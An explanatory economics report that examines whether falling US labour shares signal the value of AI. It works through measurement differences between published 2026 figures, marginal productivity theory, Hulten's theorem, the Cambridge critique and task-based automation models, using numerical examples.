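# Capital and labour shares of income as a signal of what AI is worth to the economy

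## What are the capital share and the labour share?

The labour share is the part of an economy's output that people receive as pay for their work. The capital share is the rest, and most of it goes to the owners of machines, software, buildings, land and firms. Economists have studied the split since David Ricardo in the early nineteenth century, mainly to find out who gains when an economy grows.

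A falling labour share might also show that AI is taking over work people used to do, because income should then move from wages to the software's owners. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, calls such a fall the "surefire marker" for the adoption of AI agents (programs that carry out whole tasks on their own). How reliable this marker is depends partly on economic theory and partly on how statisticians calculate the share. Correct figures for the United States in 2026 range from just under 50 per cent to 68 per cent, depending on what they include.

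### One firm's books

Suppose a firm sells $1 million worth of goods in a year and uses up $400,000 worth of materials, electricity and services bought from other firms. Its value added is the difference, $600,000. We subtract the $400,000 because it is already part of other firms' sales, and including it here would count the same output twice. The sum of value added over all producers is gross domestic product (GDP).

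Staff cost the firm 360. Its equipment loses 60 in value over the year through wear and age, which accountants call depreciation. For example, a machine that cost 300 and lasts five years loses an average of 60 a year. The price of the machine is not in the 400, because the firm does not use it up within the year. The remaining 180 goes to the owners of capital, as interest to lenders and profit to shareholders. The 400 does include office rent and subscriptions to AI services, which count as income for the businesses that charge for them.

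| | Amount | Share of gross value added (600) | Share of net value added (540) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | 360 | 60% | 66.7% |
| Depreciation | 60 | 10% | left out |
| Other income to owners | 180 | 30% | 33.3% |

The firm's labour share is 60 per cent gross of depreciation and 66.7 per cent net, and its capital share is 40 per cent gross and 33.3 per cent net. The shares differ only because the net measure subtracts depreciation, and everyone receives the same income in both cases.

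The 360 is what staff cost the firm, which is a good deal more than they take home. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the most quoted American labour share, adds benefits and the employer's payroll taxes to wages and salaries, according to the notes to its *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A chief executive's salary counts in the same way as a cleaner's, so a steady labour share can hide a large shift in pay from one group of workers to another. *Estimating the U.S. Labor Share*, the BLS article on its method, acknowledges this limit.

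Share options have their own accounting rule, which matters for technology firms because they pay many of their staff this way. An option gives an employee the right to buy the employer's shares at a price fixed in advance. The US accounts count the gain on an ordinary option, which is the market price minus the price the employee pays, as wages in the year she uses it. An engineer who received options in 2021 and used them in 2026 therefore raises the labour share of 2026, though she may have done the work years before. Shares that a firm gives an employee outright count as wages when they become hers to keep. Gains on incentive stock options, a tax-favoured type, are mostly not counted because they never pass through the payroll as wages. Once the employee owns the shares, her dividends belong to the capital share, and any further rise in the share price does not count as income because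 national accounts exclude capital gains.

### What the capital share contains

Statisticians calculate the capital share by subtracting pay from output and counting the remainder as capital's. They do not directly measure what machines produce or what they would cost to hire. The remainder combines several different things. The figures below come from *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, in which Richard DiSalvo and Erica York of the Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank, break it down for the second quarter of 2026. They start from gross domestic income (GDI), which measures GDP by adding up the income it generates.

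| Where a dollar of US gross domestic income went | Cents |
| --- | --- |
| Wages and salaries | 41.5 |
| Benefits | 8.9 |
| Depreciation | nearly 17 |
| Corporate profit after tax, interest and rent | nearly 17 |
| Income of sole owners and partnerships | 6.7 |
| Taxes on production and imports, less subsidies | 7.0 |
| Corporate income tax | 2.8 |

Pay comes to 50.4 cents of each dollar. The other 49.6 cents in the table are not all earnings of machines. About 3.6 cents is imputed rent, which is an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent the houses they live in. No cash changes hands and no firm is involved. The 6.7 cents that go to sole owners and partners include a reward for their own work, and production taxes go to the government.

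Profit is the hardest line to interpret. Suppose the firm in the example could rent equipment like its own for 100 a year, enough to cover 60 of depreciation and a normal return of 40 for the owner. That 100 is the rental price of its capital. The firm's capital share is 240, so the other 140 must come from something else, such as a patent, a brand, a lack of competitors that lets the firm charge a high markup, or a good year. The accounts do not separate these two amounts, so economists have to estimate the rental price to find how much the equipment earns. BLS does this using a rate of return, a rate of depreciation, taxes and the change in the asset's own price. The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumed return. A firm with a strong AI product and few rivals can have a rising capital share even if its computers earn the same as before.

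Taxes can change the labour share even when workers and owners receive the same amounts as before. If the firm in the example pays 30 in tariffs on its imports and passes the cost on to its customers, its sales rise to 1,030 and its value added to 630. Pay stays at 360, so the labour share falls from 60 to 57.1 per cent, although the owners have gained nothing. This matters in the United States, where taxes on production and imports grew by 87 per cent between the first quarters of 2015 and 2026, while wages and salaries grew by 68 per cent, according to *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, published by ITIF, a technology policy think tank. Prakken excludes these taxes from the denominator because producers never receive the money, so neither labour nor capital can have earned it.

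### Why the published figures differ

There is no standard measure of the labour share, as the Washington Post opinion article *Capitalists of the World Aren't Uniting Against Workers* (2026) correctly says. BLS put the share at 52.8 per cent for the second quarter of 2026. Its measure covers nonfarm business, about 76 per cent of GDP, and divides pay by value added, without subtracting depreciation or production taxes.

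Others divide employees' pay by the income of the whole economy. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* gives this ratio as 50.9 per cent for 2025, and the Wall Street Journal's Greg Ip calculated 51 per cent for the first quarter of 2026. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported 49.6 per cent for the third quarter. Prakken's series, which excludes production taxes, is near 61 per cent.

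#### The self-employed

Suppose the firm in the example has a single owner, who works there 2,000 hours a year and draws no salary. The 180 left after pay and depreciation is partly a wage for her work and partly a return on the money she put in, but her accounts don't show how much is which. Published labour shares therefore depend on an assumption about how to split the income of self-employed people like her.

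BLS assumes that the owner earns the same hourly pay as her employees. They worked 9,000 hours for 360, or 40 dollars an hour, so her 2,000 hours count as 80 of pay and the labour share is 440 out of 600, or 73.3 per cent. The alternative is to estimate the return on her capital first and count the rest of her income as pay. If she has 1,000 invested and corporations earn 6 per cent on their capital, 60 of her income is a return on capital, the other 120 is pay, and the labour share is 80 per cent. BLS prefers the hourly method for its quarterly figure because data on capital income arrive only once a year, and late. For a separate annual measure, it estimates both parts, the 80 for work and the 60 for capital, and scales them up until they add to the 180 she earned. That gives a labour share of 77 per cent. Counting only employees' pay would give 60 per cent.

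The hourly method has produced absurd results. In 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987 it credited America's sole owners and partners with more pay than their entire income, implying that their capital income was negative. Since then it may have erred the other way, by assigning too much of their income to capital. DiSalvo and York estimate that the share BLS implicitly assigns to capital has risen from less than a fifth in 1990 to about half. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, in a 2013 study that the BLS method article discusses, attributed about a third of the fall in the labour share they observed to the hourly method alone, so the adjustment can affect the trend as well as the level.

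One way to avoid dividing owners' income between wages and profits is to look only at corporations, which report the two separately. The Richmond Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, notes that the corporate figure moves closely with the headline one, and that no method of dividing owners' income is clearly more accurate than the others. Looking only at corporations does not remove the problem entirely, because an owner who incorporates her business still has some choice over how much to take as salary and how much as profit. Comparing countries is also harder because, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's handbook, "mixed income" under international accounting rules includes some rent, interest and depreciation that American proprietors' income omits, but covers a narrower set of businesses.

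#### Gross or net

If the example firm's 300 machine lasts three years instead of five, depreciation rises from 60 to 100 a year and the owners' other income falls to 140. The gross labour share stays at 60 per cent, but the net labour share rises from 66.7 to 72 per cent. The gap between the two shares matters more as firms invest in servers and software, which go out of date faster than buildings. According to Bureau of Economic Analysis figures, depreciation rose from 10 per cent of US gross domestic income in 1929 to nearly 17 per cent in mid-2026.

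The BLS economists use net output to judge how far workers share in what the economy can consume, and gross output to judge whether pay keeps up with productivity. I think a similar but not identical division applies to AI.

A firm choosing between a worker and a machine compares the worker's pay with the full cost of using the machine, including wear, so the gross share is more useful for studying which inputs matter, while the net share is more useful for studying who is getting richer.

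DiSalvo and York use a net measure, which gives the highest of the 2026 figures. After subtracting depreciation and taxes, they find that pay was 68.3 per cent of income in the second quarter. Their method slightly raises labour's share because it counts profits after corporate income tax but pay before workers' income tax. Adding the corporate tax back to profits lowers the figure to about 66 per cent, still well above the "half" reported in headlines.

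#### Housing and government

Owner-occupied housing adds imputed rent to output but employs almost no workers, so it lowers the labour share. Government raises it, because most of what government produces is not sold and statisticians value it at cost, which is largely pay and includes no profit. Adding a public office with value added of 120, of which 100 is pay, to the worked firm raises the combined labour share from 60 to 63.9 per cent. Adding owner-occupied houses with an imputed rent of 80 instead lowers it to 52.9 per cent. Adding both gives 57.5 per cent.

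BLS leaves out government and housing, along with nonprofit institutions and farms, partly because an output figure derived from inputs can reveal nothing about productivity. For the first quarter of 2026 the BLS labour share was 54.1 per cent, against Ip's 51. *Labor share of income hits record low as corporate profits soar*, an article on the socialist news site WSWS, attributes the higher BLS figure to the exclusion of government, nonprofits and housing. Of these, only the exclusion of housing raises the figure, while leaving out government and nonprofits lowers it. The pay that BLS credits to the self-employed also raises it.

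Production taxes explain most of the gap between 54.1 and Prakken's 61 per cent. They take 7.0 cents of each dollar the whole economy produces. If they all fell on nonfarm business, they would be about 9 per cent of the sector's value added, and removing them would raise 54.1 to 59.6 per cent. The remaining point or so presumably comes from data revisions and from coverage, since Prakken's series is for private business and omits government enterprises such as the postal service.

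| Measure | 2026 figure | Covers | Self-employed | Depreciation | Production taxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, quarterly | 52.8% (second quarter) | Nonfarm business | Credited with employees' hourly pay | In | In |
| Employees' pay over gross domestic income | 51% (first quarter), 49.6% (third) | Whole economy | No pay credited | In | In |
| Haver Analytics | About 61% (first quarter) | Private nonfarm business | Not specified | In | Out |
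| DiSalvo and York | 68.3% (second quarter) | Whole economy | Kept as a separate 9.1% | Out | Out |

In the rest of this report, "the US labour share" means the quarterly BLS figure unless labelled otherwise. That series goes back to 1947, and most of the debate is about it. The tax-free version is a better guide when tariffs have changed, and the net version is better when the question is what owners gain. BLS also publishes its series as an index with 2017 set to 100. The index was 93.7 in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm Business Sector*), so the labour share was about 6 per cent lower than in 2017, a fall of between three and four percentage points.

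## Why would an input's share of income show how valuable it is?

A falling labour share is evidence about the value of machines only if what an input earns depends on what it adds to output. Marginal productivity theory, which economists developed in the 1890s, gives a reason to expect this. The theory begins with an employer deciding whether to hire one more worker.

### From pay to output

Suppose an economy grows 1,000 tonnes of grain a year with 100 workers and 50 identical machines. A worker is paid 6 tonnes a year and a machine rents for 8. An employer compares the wage with the worker's marginal product, the extra grain one more worker would produce with the same number of machines. If that is 7 tonnes, she hires. Each new worker adds a little less than the one before, because more people share the same machines, and she stops hiring when the last one adds 6. The English economist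 Philip Wicksteed, in *An Essay on the Co-ordination of the Laws of Distribution* (1894), described employers as following this rule. By the same rule, they rent machines until the last one adds 8 tonnes.

The argument holds only under competition, because the employer has to take the wage and the price of grain as given. Competition also stops her from underpaying. If a worker adds 7 tonnes and earns 6, a rival employer gains by offering him 6.5.

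The 100 workers together receive 600 of the 1,000 tonnes, so the labour share is 0.6. Now add one worker. That is 1 per cent more labour, and it yields 6 more tonnes, or 0.6 per cent more grain. This second 0.6 is labour's output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1 per cent. The two figures match because of how they are built:

labour share = wage × workers ÷ output

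output elasticity of labour = marginal product × workers ÷ output

When the wage equals the marginal product, the right-hand sides are the same. The same holds for the machines. They earn 400 tonnes, a share of 0.4, and one more machine (2 per cent more capital) raises output by 8 tonnes, or 0.8 per cent.

Wages and machine rents come from separate markets, and the hiring rule alone would allow them to add up to 900 or 1,100 tonnes instead of the whole harvest of 1,000. They add up to 1,000 if the economy has constant returns to scale, which means that 1 per cent more of every input yields 1 per cent more output. One per cent more workers adds 6 tonnes and 1 per cent more machines adds 4, which together make the 10 tonnes that constant returns imply. Multiplying by a hundred gives 600 tonnes for wages and 400 for machine rents, or 1,000 in total. Wicksteed proved the general result with small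 increments like these, after a much longer proof that used the theory of rent. Alfred Flux, who reviewed the essay in 1894, pointed out that the result follows in one line from a theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler.

If 1 per cent more of every input yielded 1.2 per cent more grain, paying each input its marginal product would take 1,200 tonnes from a harvest of 1,000, which is impossible. Wicksteed thought constant returns were nearly true for a firm with a small part of its market, and plainly false for a monopoly, which has to cut its price to sell more.

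### What people produce and what they deserve

The American economist John Bates Clark, in *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), reached the same rule for wages and interest separately. *J.B. Clark and P.H. Wicksteed*, from Vaggi and Groenewegen's history of economic thought (2003), treats his analysis as the logical first step and Wicksteed's adding-up result as the next.

Clark held that free competition gives every input "the amount of wealth which that agent creates". He also drew a moral conclusion, that the system therefore follows the principle on which property rights rest.

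The moral conclusion does not follow from the arithmetic. If 20 more machines arrive in the grain economy and the shares stay at 0.6 and 0.4, each worker's marginal product rises from 6 tonnes to about 6.9, though nobody works harder or better. If 20 more workers arrive instead, it falls to about 5.6. So what a worker "creates" in Clark's sense depends on how many other workers and machines there are. And the machine's 8 tonnes go to its owner, whether she built it or inherited it.

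Fiorito and Vatiero, who studied the American reception of Clark's book, found attacks on its ethics from almost every part of the profession, including the economists closest to him in theory. In 1955 Fritz Machlup, quoted in HET Website's *The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution*, asked readers to "forget or disregard" what Clark had written about marginal productivity. The match between share and elasticity doesn't depend on Clark's ethics. It describes what one more worker or machine would add, and it would hold even if everyone thought the distribution of machines was unjust.

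### Water, diamonds and electricity

An input's share of income does not measure how much output would be lost without it. The grain economy would have no harvest without workers and perhaps very little without machines, so by that measure each input is responsible for nearly all of the output, and the claims overlap. An essay on the elasticity of supply in the collection *Economic essays* puts their total, with land included, at nearly four times the output, which is more than any economy could pay its inputs.

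Adam Smith posed the same puzzle about goods in 1776. Water is indispensable but cheap, while diamonds are a luxury but expensive. The usual answer is that a price reflects the value of the last unit. People have so much water that they use the last litre to wash a car, so its price reflects what that use is worth, even though the first litre keeps someone alive. Diamonds are so scarce that even the last one goes to a buyer who wants it badly. Wicksteed started from the principle that a good's value depends on how having a little more or less of it would change people's satisfaction, and then applied it to workers and land.

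Electricity is the standard modern example of an input whose share understates its value. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare it with the retailer Walmart. Each has sales worth roughly 4 per cent of US GDP, but losing half the country's power supply would do more harm than losing half of Walmart, because shoppers can go to another store while a factory without power cannot run on anything else at short notice.

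The comparison uses sales because of a theorem that Charles Hulten proved in 1978. Suppose power stations get 1 per cent more electricity from the same fuel, staff and equipment. The extra electricity is worth 1 per cent of their sales. Other firms will then use more power and move workers around. If markets are competitive, those adjustments add almost nothing to GDP, because every worker and machine was already where it was worth most, and small changes to the best arrangement barely affect output. So the percentage effect on GDP is the percentage improvement multiplied by the producer's sales as a share of GDP. In a worked example in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks, and the Impact of Globalization* (2025), a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending loses 10 per cent of its productivity, and output falls by 2 per cent.

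The right weight for a producer is its sales, which cover materials as well as pay and profit, so producers' weights add up to more than one. For labour or any other basic input, the weight is its share of income, as in the grain economy. Hulten's theorem therefore extends the match between share and elasticity from one farm to an economy of many different firms that buy from each other, without assuming that the economy behaves like a single firm.

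By the theorem, if AI companies' sales came to 1 per cent of GDP, a 10 per cent improvement in AI would raise GDP by about 0.1 per cent. The gain would be the same whether firms used AI to tidy up emails or depended on it for systems that their staff no longer knew how to run, so a low share does not rule out heavy dependence.

### Why shares are a guide only to small changes

Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes, and Baqaee and Farhi worked out what happens when changes are large. An input's share determines how much output falls for each per cent of the input lost, and that share changes as the input becomes scarcer. Whether it rises or falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to something else when a price rises. If the elasticity is below one, buyers have few alternatives, so the price rises by proportionally more than the quantity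 falls and the input takes a growing share of spending. Each further per cent lost then reduces output by more than the one before.

The oil crises of the 1970s are an example. The world spent 1.8 per cent of its GDP on crude oil in 1972 and 7.6 per cent in 1979. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that oil production fell 13 per cent below its trend.

| Weight for the 13 per cent loss of oil | Share of world GDP | Estimated loss of world output |
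| --- | --- | --- |
| Share before the shock | 1.8% | 0.23% |
| Average of the shares before and after | 4.7% | 0.61% |

Oil's share before the shock understated the damage by a factor of about 2.6. That factor does not depend on the size of the fall in production, which is open to dispute, but calculating it requires the later share. An economist in 1972, who had only the 1.8 per cent figure, would have needed to know how hard oil was to replace in order to estimate the damage.

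Baqaee and Farhi also simulated the US economy industry by industry. They set the elasticity of substitution at 0.5 between materials and everything else a firm uses, and close to zero between one material and another, in line with other economists' estimates. The oil and gas industry has similar sales to retail trade, and small shocks to either had similar effects. But a large negative shock to oil and gas did much more harm than one to retail trade. Almost every industry uses oil and gas, and its producers buy few materials, so the economy cannot make up the loss by sending them more supplies.

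The error can also build up slowly. If each industry had kept its 1948 share of sales, American productivity (output from a given quantity of inputs) would have grown by about 87 per cent by 2014. It grew by 68 per cent because industries with slow productivity growth took a growing share of sales.

Shares stay accurate for changes of any size only under the Cobb–Douglas production function, a formula in which the elasticity of substitution is exactly one and shares never change. Economists often use it because it is easy to work with. Under this formula, oil's share of income would stay the same during an embargo, and an input's share would stay the same if it became cheap and plentiful. That second case determines whether machines can do more of the work for a smaller share of income.

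### Markups and wage-setting power

Firms with little competition do not follow the hiring rule of the grain economy. The firm in the earlier example has $600,000 of value added, pays its staff $360,000 and could rent its equipment for $100,000. If the remaining $140,000 is profit from a markup, the firm charges more than it costs to produce one more unit. To sell more, it would have to lower its price for all its customers, so it stops hiring while another worker would still add goods worth more than the wage.

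The firm spends 460 on inputs, of which 360, or 78 per cent, goes to labour. With constant returns, labour's output elasticity equals its share of costs, 0.78, which is higher than its share of income, 0.6. One per cent more labour would cost the firm 3.6 and add goods worth 4.7 at current prices.

Employers who can set wages create a similar gap. A hospital that is the only one in its town has to raise pay for all its nurses to attract one more, so it also stops hiring while an extra nurse would still add more than the wage. If it pays a fifth less than an extra nurse adds to the value of its output, a labour share of 0.6 corresponds to an elasticity of output with respect to labour of 0.75. In both cases, labour's share understates how much it matters to output.

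Wicksteed warned that he had established no presumption that "industries concentrated in a few hands come under this law". Baqaee and Farhi (2018), in *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, acknowledge that income shares no longer equal output elasticities in a whole economy with such distortions. Their teaching slides, *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium* (2020), extend Hulten's theorem to inefficient economies, but the extended formula needs information about the distortions as well as the shares. Hulten's theorem also fails when firms have only partial information, according to a proof in *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026). A small shock to a sector with small sales can then have a large effect on welfare.

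One reply is to use shares of cost, as in the calculation above, though these are only as accurate as the estimated rental price of the equipment.

A better reply, when comparing AI with wages, is that a firm's own markup cancels out when we compare two of its inputs. The firm above spends 3.6 times as much on staff as on equipment, and labour's elasticity is 3.6 times that of equipment (0.78 against 0.22), whatever the firm charges its customers. An AI seller's markup doesn't distort the comparison for its customers either, because a customer who takes the price as given buys AI until the last dollar spent on it brings in a dollar. A firm's power to set wages doesn't cancel out, because it lowers only one of the two payments, so a company that underpays its staff will look more dependent on software than it is.

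Changes in these shares over time are harder to interpret. Labour's share can fall because markups have risen or because machines have become more important, and we can't tell which from the share alone. Economists disagree about how much of the American decline is due to markups.

### The Cambridge objections

In 1953 Joan Robinson, of the University of Cambridge, criticised the aggregate production function, a formula that treats a whole economy as turning one quantity of labour and one quantity of capital into output. She objected to treating capital as a single quantity. Forklift trucks and floor space have no common unit, so economists add them up by price. But the price of a machine depends on the rate of interest and on wages. If these change, the measured quantity of capital changes too, even if the machines and buildings stay the same. Explaining the return on capital by the quantity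 of capital is therefore circular.

Her allies added examples of reswitching, in which one production method is cheapest at high interest rates, another at middling rates, and the first again at low rates. Cheaper capital therefore does not reliably lead firms to use more of it per worker. Robert Solow and Paul Samuelson, of MIT in Cambridge, Massachusetts, defended the function. In their 2018 paper, Baqaee and Farhi conclude that the English side won the argument, but that economists kept using the function because it was convenient and the critics had no workable replacement.

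Their own answer is to count each kind of machine as a separate input instead of adding machines together, and to build the economy up from individual producers. Each kind then has its own share of income and its own elasticity. A total capital share of 0.4 then means only that output would rise by 0.4 per cent if the economy had 1 per cent more of every kind of capital at once. On this view, payments for one kind of capital, such as AI, are easier to interpret than the capital share as a whole.

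The economist Bertram Schefold argues that reswitching is too rare to matter. Petri (2025), in *The Cambridge Critique and Professor Schefold*, answers that nobody knows how rare it is, because the data cover only the methods that firms adopted and not the ones they could have adopted. He adds that even a single case would show that capital has no quantity independent of prices, and he concludes that bargaining power may set wages instead. This would seriously weaken a theory of what determines wages, but it matters less for using income shares to measure value, because that takes wages as given. If a union and an employer fix the wage and the employer then decides how many people to hire at that wage, the last person hired still adds about as much value as she costs.

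The other objection is to the evidence economists have often cited for the theory, which is that Cobb–Douglas functions fit national data very well, with elasticities close to the income shares. In *Laws of production and laws of algebra*, an expanded version of a 1974 note, Anwar Shaikh shows that this fit is guaranteed when the income shares are stable. By definition, value added equals the wage times labour plus the profit rate times capital. If the labour share stays near 0.66, output growth therefore equals 0.66 times the sum of wage growth and labour growth, plus 0.34 times the sum of profit-rate growth and capital growth. Grouping the wage and profit-rate terms as "technical progress" gives a Cobb–Douglas function whose elasticities are the income shares, without any assumption about technology or hiring.

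To make the point, Shaikh invented an economy whose data spell HUMBUG when plotted as output per worker against capital per worker. He gave it the real profit shares of the United States and applied the method Solow used in his 1957 study of American growth. The Cobb–Douglas function fitted almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99, and its capital elasticity of 0.34 was the same as the average profit share.

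Solow replied in 1974 that he had never meant his study as a test of the theory. He had assumed that shares equal elasticities in order to measure technical progress. When he refitted the HUMBUG data with a steady time trend in place of the progress term calculated from shares, the relationship vanished. Felipe and McCombie (2025), in *The Aggregate Production Function*, ran the same check on Solow's own American data and estimated a slightly negative elasticity of capital, so the real data failed the check too.

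The critics are right on the statistical point, and Solow partly concedes it in his first reply. If the equality of share and elasticity was assumed, a good fit cannot confirm it.

Felipe and McCombie go further by simulating ten firms with a technology in which labour's true elasticity is 0.25 and capital's is 0.75. Every firm sets its price a third above its labour cost per unit, and that rule alone fixes the labour share at 0.75. A regression on the firms' money values then returned elasticities of 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for capital, the reverse of the true values. The example proves that shares can be a very poor guide to technology. But these firms never compare what a worker costs with what she adds, and the theory depends on that comparison. Firms with the same technology that did compare would replace workers with machines until labour's share of their costs was 0.25. To find out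 whether real employers come close to this, economists need cases in which a firm gained or lost workers for some outside reason, with its output measured in physical units before and after.

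## Can machines do more of the work and still earn a smaller share?

Machines can do more of the work and still earn a smaller share of income if their price falls faster than firms increase their use of them. A farm that rents three times as many machines per worker, at a tenth of the old price, spends less on machines relative to wages, even though the machines do more. How many more machines a firm rents when the price falls depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers.

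John Hicks introduced the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in 1932, and Joan Robinson reached the idea independently a year later. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) calls her definition the more popular one. In competitive markets, it is the percentage change in machines per worker divided by the percentage change in the wage relative to the rental price of a machine. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to machine rental prices and firms respond with 0.5 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5.

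### From prices to shares

Each share is a bill divided by total income, so their ratio is one bill divided by the other:

capital share ÷ labour share = (rental price × machines) ÷ (wage × workers)

The right-hand side is machines per worker divided by the ratio of wage to rent. If that ratio rises tenfold, machines per worker rise by ten to the power of the elasticity. Dividing by ten takes one off the power, which gives the general rule:

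capital share ÷ labour share = constant × (wage ÷ rental price)^(elasticity − 1)

When the elasticity is below one, the exponent is negative, so machines earn a smaller share as they get cheaper. When the elasticity is one, the exponent is zero and the shares stay constant, which is the Cobb–Douglas case. When it is above one, machines earn a larger share as they get cheaper. The rule assumes that the elasticity is constant and that firms minimise their costs at the going wage and rent. It does not cover profit from a markup, which published capital shares include.

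In the grain economy of the last section, 100 workers earned 6 tonnes each and 50 machines rented for 8 tonnes each, so machines received 40 per cent of income. Suppose the rent of a machine, relative to the wage, falls to a tenth of what it was.

| Elasticity of substitution | Machines per 100 workers (50 before) | Machine rents for every 600 tonnes of wages (400 before) | Capital share (40% before) |
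| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 100 | 80 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 158 | 126 | 17% |
| 1 | 500 | 400 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 1,581 | 1,265 | 68% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, firms use about three times as many machines per worker, but the capital share still falls by more than half. Extra machines soon add little to the harvest because there are only 100 people to work with them. With 158 machines the harvest grows from 1,000 tonnes to about 1,376, and no number of machines could raise it above 1,667.

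Rents need not fall for any of this to happen. A machine that does ten times as much for the same rent is ten times cheaper per unit of capability, and AI has become cheaper mostly in this way. *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), adjusts the launch prices of 19 AI models for capability using a benchmark index. It estimates that the price of a given capability fell by 38.5 per cent a year between March 2023 and March 2026. At that pace the price would fall to a tenth in under five years, though with only three years of data the margin of error is wide (14 to 56 per cent a year). AI is still a small part of all capital, so the price of machines in general is falling much more slowly.

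Economists who model cheaper AI get opposite results from the same price fall, depending on the elasticity of substitution they choose between AI and workers. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models a 1 per cent fall in the price of imported AI in a Latin American economy. If AI substitutes for registered workers, demand for them falls and more people end up in informal jobs, but if it complements them, registered employment, wages and investment all grow.

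### When a task changes hands

The two-input rule leaves out what most people mean by automation, which is machines taking over tasks from people. Firms rent more machines per worker in the last row of the table than in the first, but the formula doesn't show which tasks the machines do. Economists use task models to track that.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) studies American growth using a model in which output depends on many tasks, such as tilling, planting and harvesting. A machine or a person can do any of them, so the two are perfect substitutes within a task, but each has its own productivity at each task. The firm gives a task to a machine as soon as a dollar spent renting the machine gets more of it done than a dollar of wages.

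One task cannot easily substitute for another. More ploughing, for example, does not make up for a crop that nobody harvests. Such tasks are called weak links, because the slowest one limits the whole. In the model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is therefore well below one.

With two tasks and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's simplest formula makes output equal to the product of the two amounts divided by their sum. If each task runs at 10 units, output is 5. Raising one task tenfold, to 100, raises output to 9.1. However much that task grows, output can't exceed 10, the amount of the other task. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example from research, where computers invert matrices extremely fast but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

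Suppose the grain economy has ten equally important tasks that all cost the same. Machines do four and people do six, so the capital share is 40 per cent.

Machines can get better at the four tasks they already do. If this cuts the cost of those tasks relative to human ones to a tenth of what it was, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, firms do about 3.2 times as much of each machine task but spend about 0.32 times as much on it. The four machine tasks then take 1.26 units of spending against 6 for the human tasks, so the capital share falls to 17 per cent, as in the two-input calculation.

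Machines can instead take over a fifth task. The firm switches when a machine costs the same as a person, so at first it spends as much on the task as before, but the money goes to capital instead of labour. The capital share rises from 40 to 50 per cent. If machines then keep getting better at that task, that task's share of spending starts to shrink too.

| Tasks done by machines, out of ten | Cost of a machine task relative to a human one | Capital share |
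| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Same | 40% |
| 5 | Same | 50% |
| 4 | A tenth | 17% |
| 6 | A tenth | 32% |
| 7 | A tenth | 42% |
| 9 | A tenth | 74% |
| 9 | A hundredth | 47% |

Machines that do six tasks at a tenth of the cost earn 32 per cent of income, which is less than they earned when they did four. With seven tasks they earn 42 per cent, about the same as when they did four. An economist therefore can't tell from a steady capital share alone whether machines have stood still or have improved and spread quickly.

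Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed in 2024 that the two forces can offset each other indefinitely, so an economy can keep automating while it grows at a steady rate and its capital and labour shares stay stable. Something like this seems to have happened in the United States. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. That alone would have pushed the capital share down.

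They also calculate productivity the older way, with one figure for all capital and one for all labour. Since 1950, the labour figure for private business has risen by 2.3 per cent a year, while the capital figure has fallen by 1.0 per cent a year. The task model explains how the capital figure could fall in a period that produced the modern computer. As machines take on more tasks, a given stock of machines is spread more thinly over them, which lowers measured productivity per machine even while every machine is improving.

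The 3-point estimate depends on strong assumptions. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3 and assume that firms on average automate the tasks with high labour costs first. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated by each year, a step they call heroic. I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

### Farms and computers

In Jones and Tonetti's data, American farm output from a given quantity of inputs grew by 3.3 per cent a year between 1950 and 2021, a roughly tenfold rise, compared with 1.2 per cent a year for private business as a whole. Machines took over much of the farm work, and capital's share of income averaged 57 per cent in farming, against 35 per cent in private business.

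But farms themselves produced only $222.3 billion in 2023, about 0.8 per cent of US GDP, according to USDA Economic Research Service's *Ag and food sectors and the economy*. Farming's share of GDP shrank as its productivity rose, because people do not eat ten times as much when food becomes easy to grow. If capital still earned 57 per cent of farm income, all the capital on American farms would receive less than half a per cent of GDP. Agriculture, food and related industries together made up 5.5 per cent of GDP, so most of that money goes to later stages such as food processing, shops and restaurants, where people still do much of the work.

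Computers are a closer comparison with AI. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, and the price of computing has fallen steeply. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American private business rose from around 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. They see this fall as what an elasticity below one would produce.

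That explanation fits the years after 2000 but not the boom, when computing was also getting cheaper but its share rose. The task model can accommodate both periods. In the late 1990s firms may have moved work onto computers faster than computers got cheaper, and later they may have moved it more slowly than prices fell. The decline does not extend to all digital capital. Bontadini and colleagues find that the income share of software and software research has risen sharply since 2017.

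### How large is the elasticity?

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour were above one, cheaper machines would be enough to explain a falling labour share. In 2014, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated that it was above one and attributed the worldwide fall in the labour share to cheaper investment goods. Thomas Piketty's account of the same period, which relies on the accumulation of capital, also requires an elasticity above one. Andrew Glover and Jacob Short later argued that biases had produced Karabarbounis and Neiman's high estimate.

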